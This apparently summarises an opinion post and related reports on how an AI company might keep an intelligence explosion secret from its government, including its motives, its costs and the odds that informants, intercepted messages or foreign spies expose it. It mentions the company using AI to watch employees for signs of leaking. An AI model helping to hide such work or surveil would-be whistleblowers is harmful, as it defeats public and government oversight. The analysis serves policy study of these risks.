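*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an opinion post, gives reasons a company might keep an intelligence explosion secret. The company might fear that the government would slow it down or take it over, or that competitors would redouble their efforts if they knew. It would also have less need to sell its best model if that model was more valuable for research. The post describes a secret intelligence explosion as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

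Secrecy might not slow the group much, because it could use the company's own chips. It would mainly lose the help of colleagues who don't know the secret. The post predicts that this will matter less as AI improves, and describes a few scientists directing thousands of AI workers, whose memories the company could erase. The company could also use AI to watch the remaining employees for signs that one was about to talk.

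Money is a more serious obstacle. The post's middle guess for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, from a range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Investors usually want to see growing sales before they provide that much, though income from weaker models could help. One reader doubts that the payoff would be so large, since competitors' cheap models could do much of the same work.

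Colleagues outside the group would probably notice first. They might see that a large share of the chips had gone to a project nobody would discuss, but they might find it hard to convince anyone. As the post points out, the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that it might dismiss a researcher who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun. Another reader suggests that the researcher would need proof, such as the model's research results or a large volume of internal messages.

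The group may not need to keep its secret for long. If the explosion lasted three months, even the four independent signals used earlier would have only a $1 - 0.7^{4 \times 0.25} = 30\%$ chance of exposing it. Two of those signals, electricity and equipment purchases, would reveal little because the company's data centres are already public knowledge. With only the informant and the intercepted messages, the chance of exposure falls to 16%.

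A foreign government might discover a company's secret progress before the company's own government did. Harris and Harris point out that Chinese agencies can spy on American companies, which American agencies can't lawfully do. They think China may at any given time know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project require reports when models show worrying capabilities, and protect whistleblowers and staff who dissent. A company that wanted to hide its progress from the government would have reason to avoid such measures.

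*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government about the AI systems they use internally and receive energy and better security in return. The government would know about this work without the company having to announce it. But more officials would know too, and a company that feared a takeover might still prefer to say nothing.
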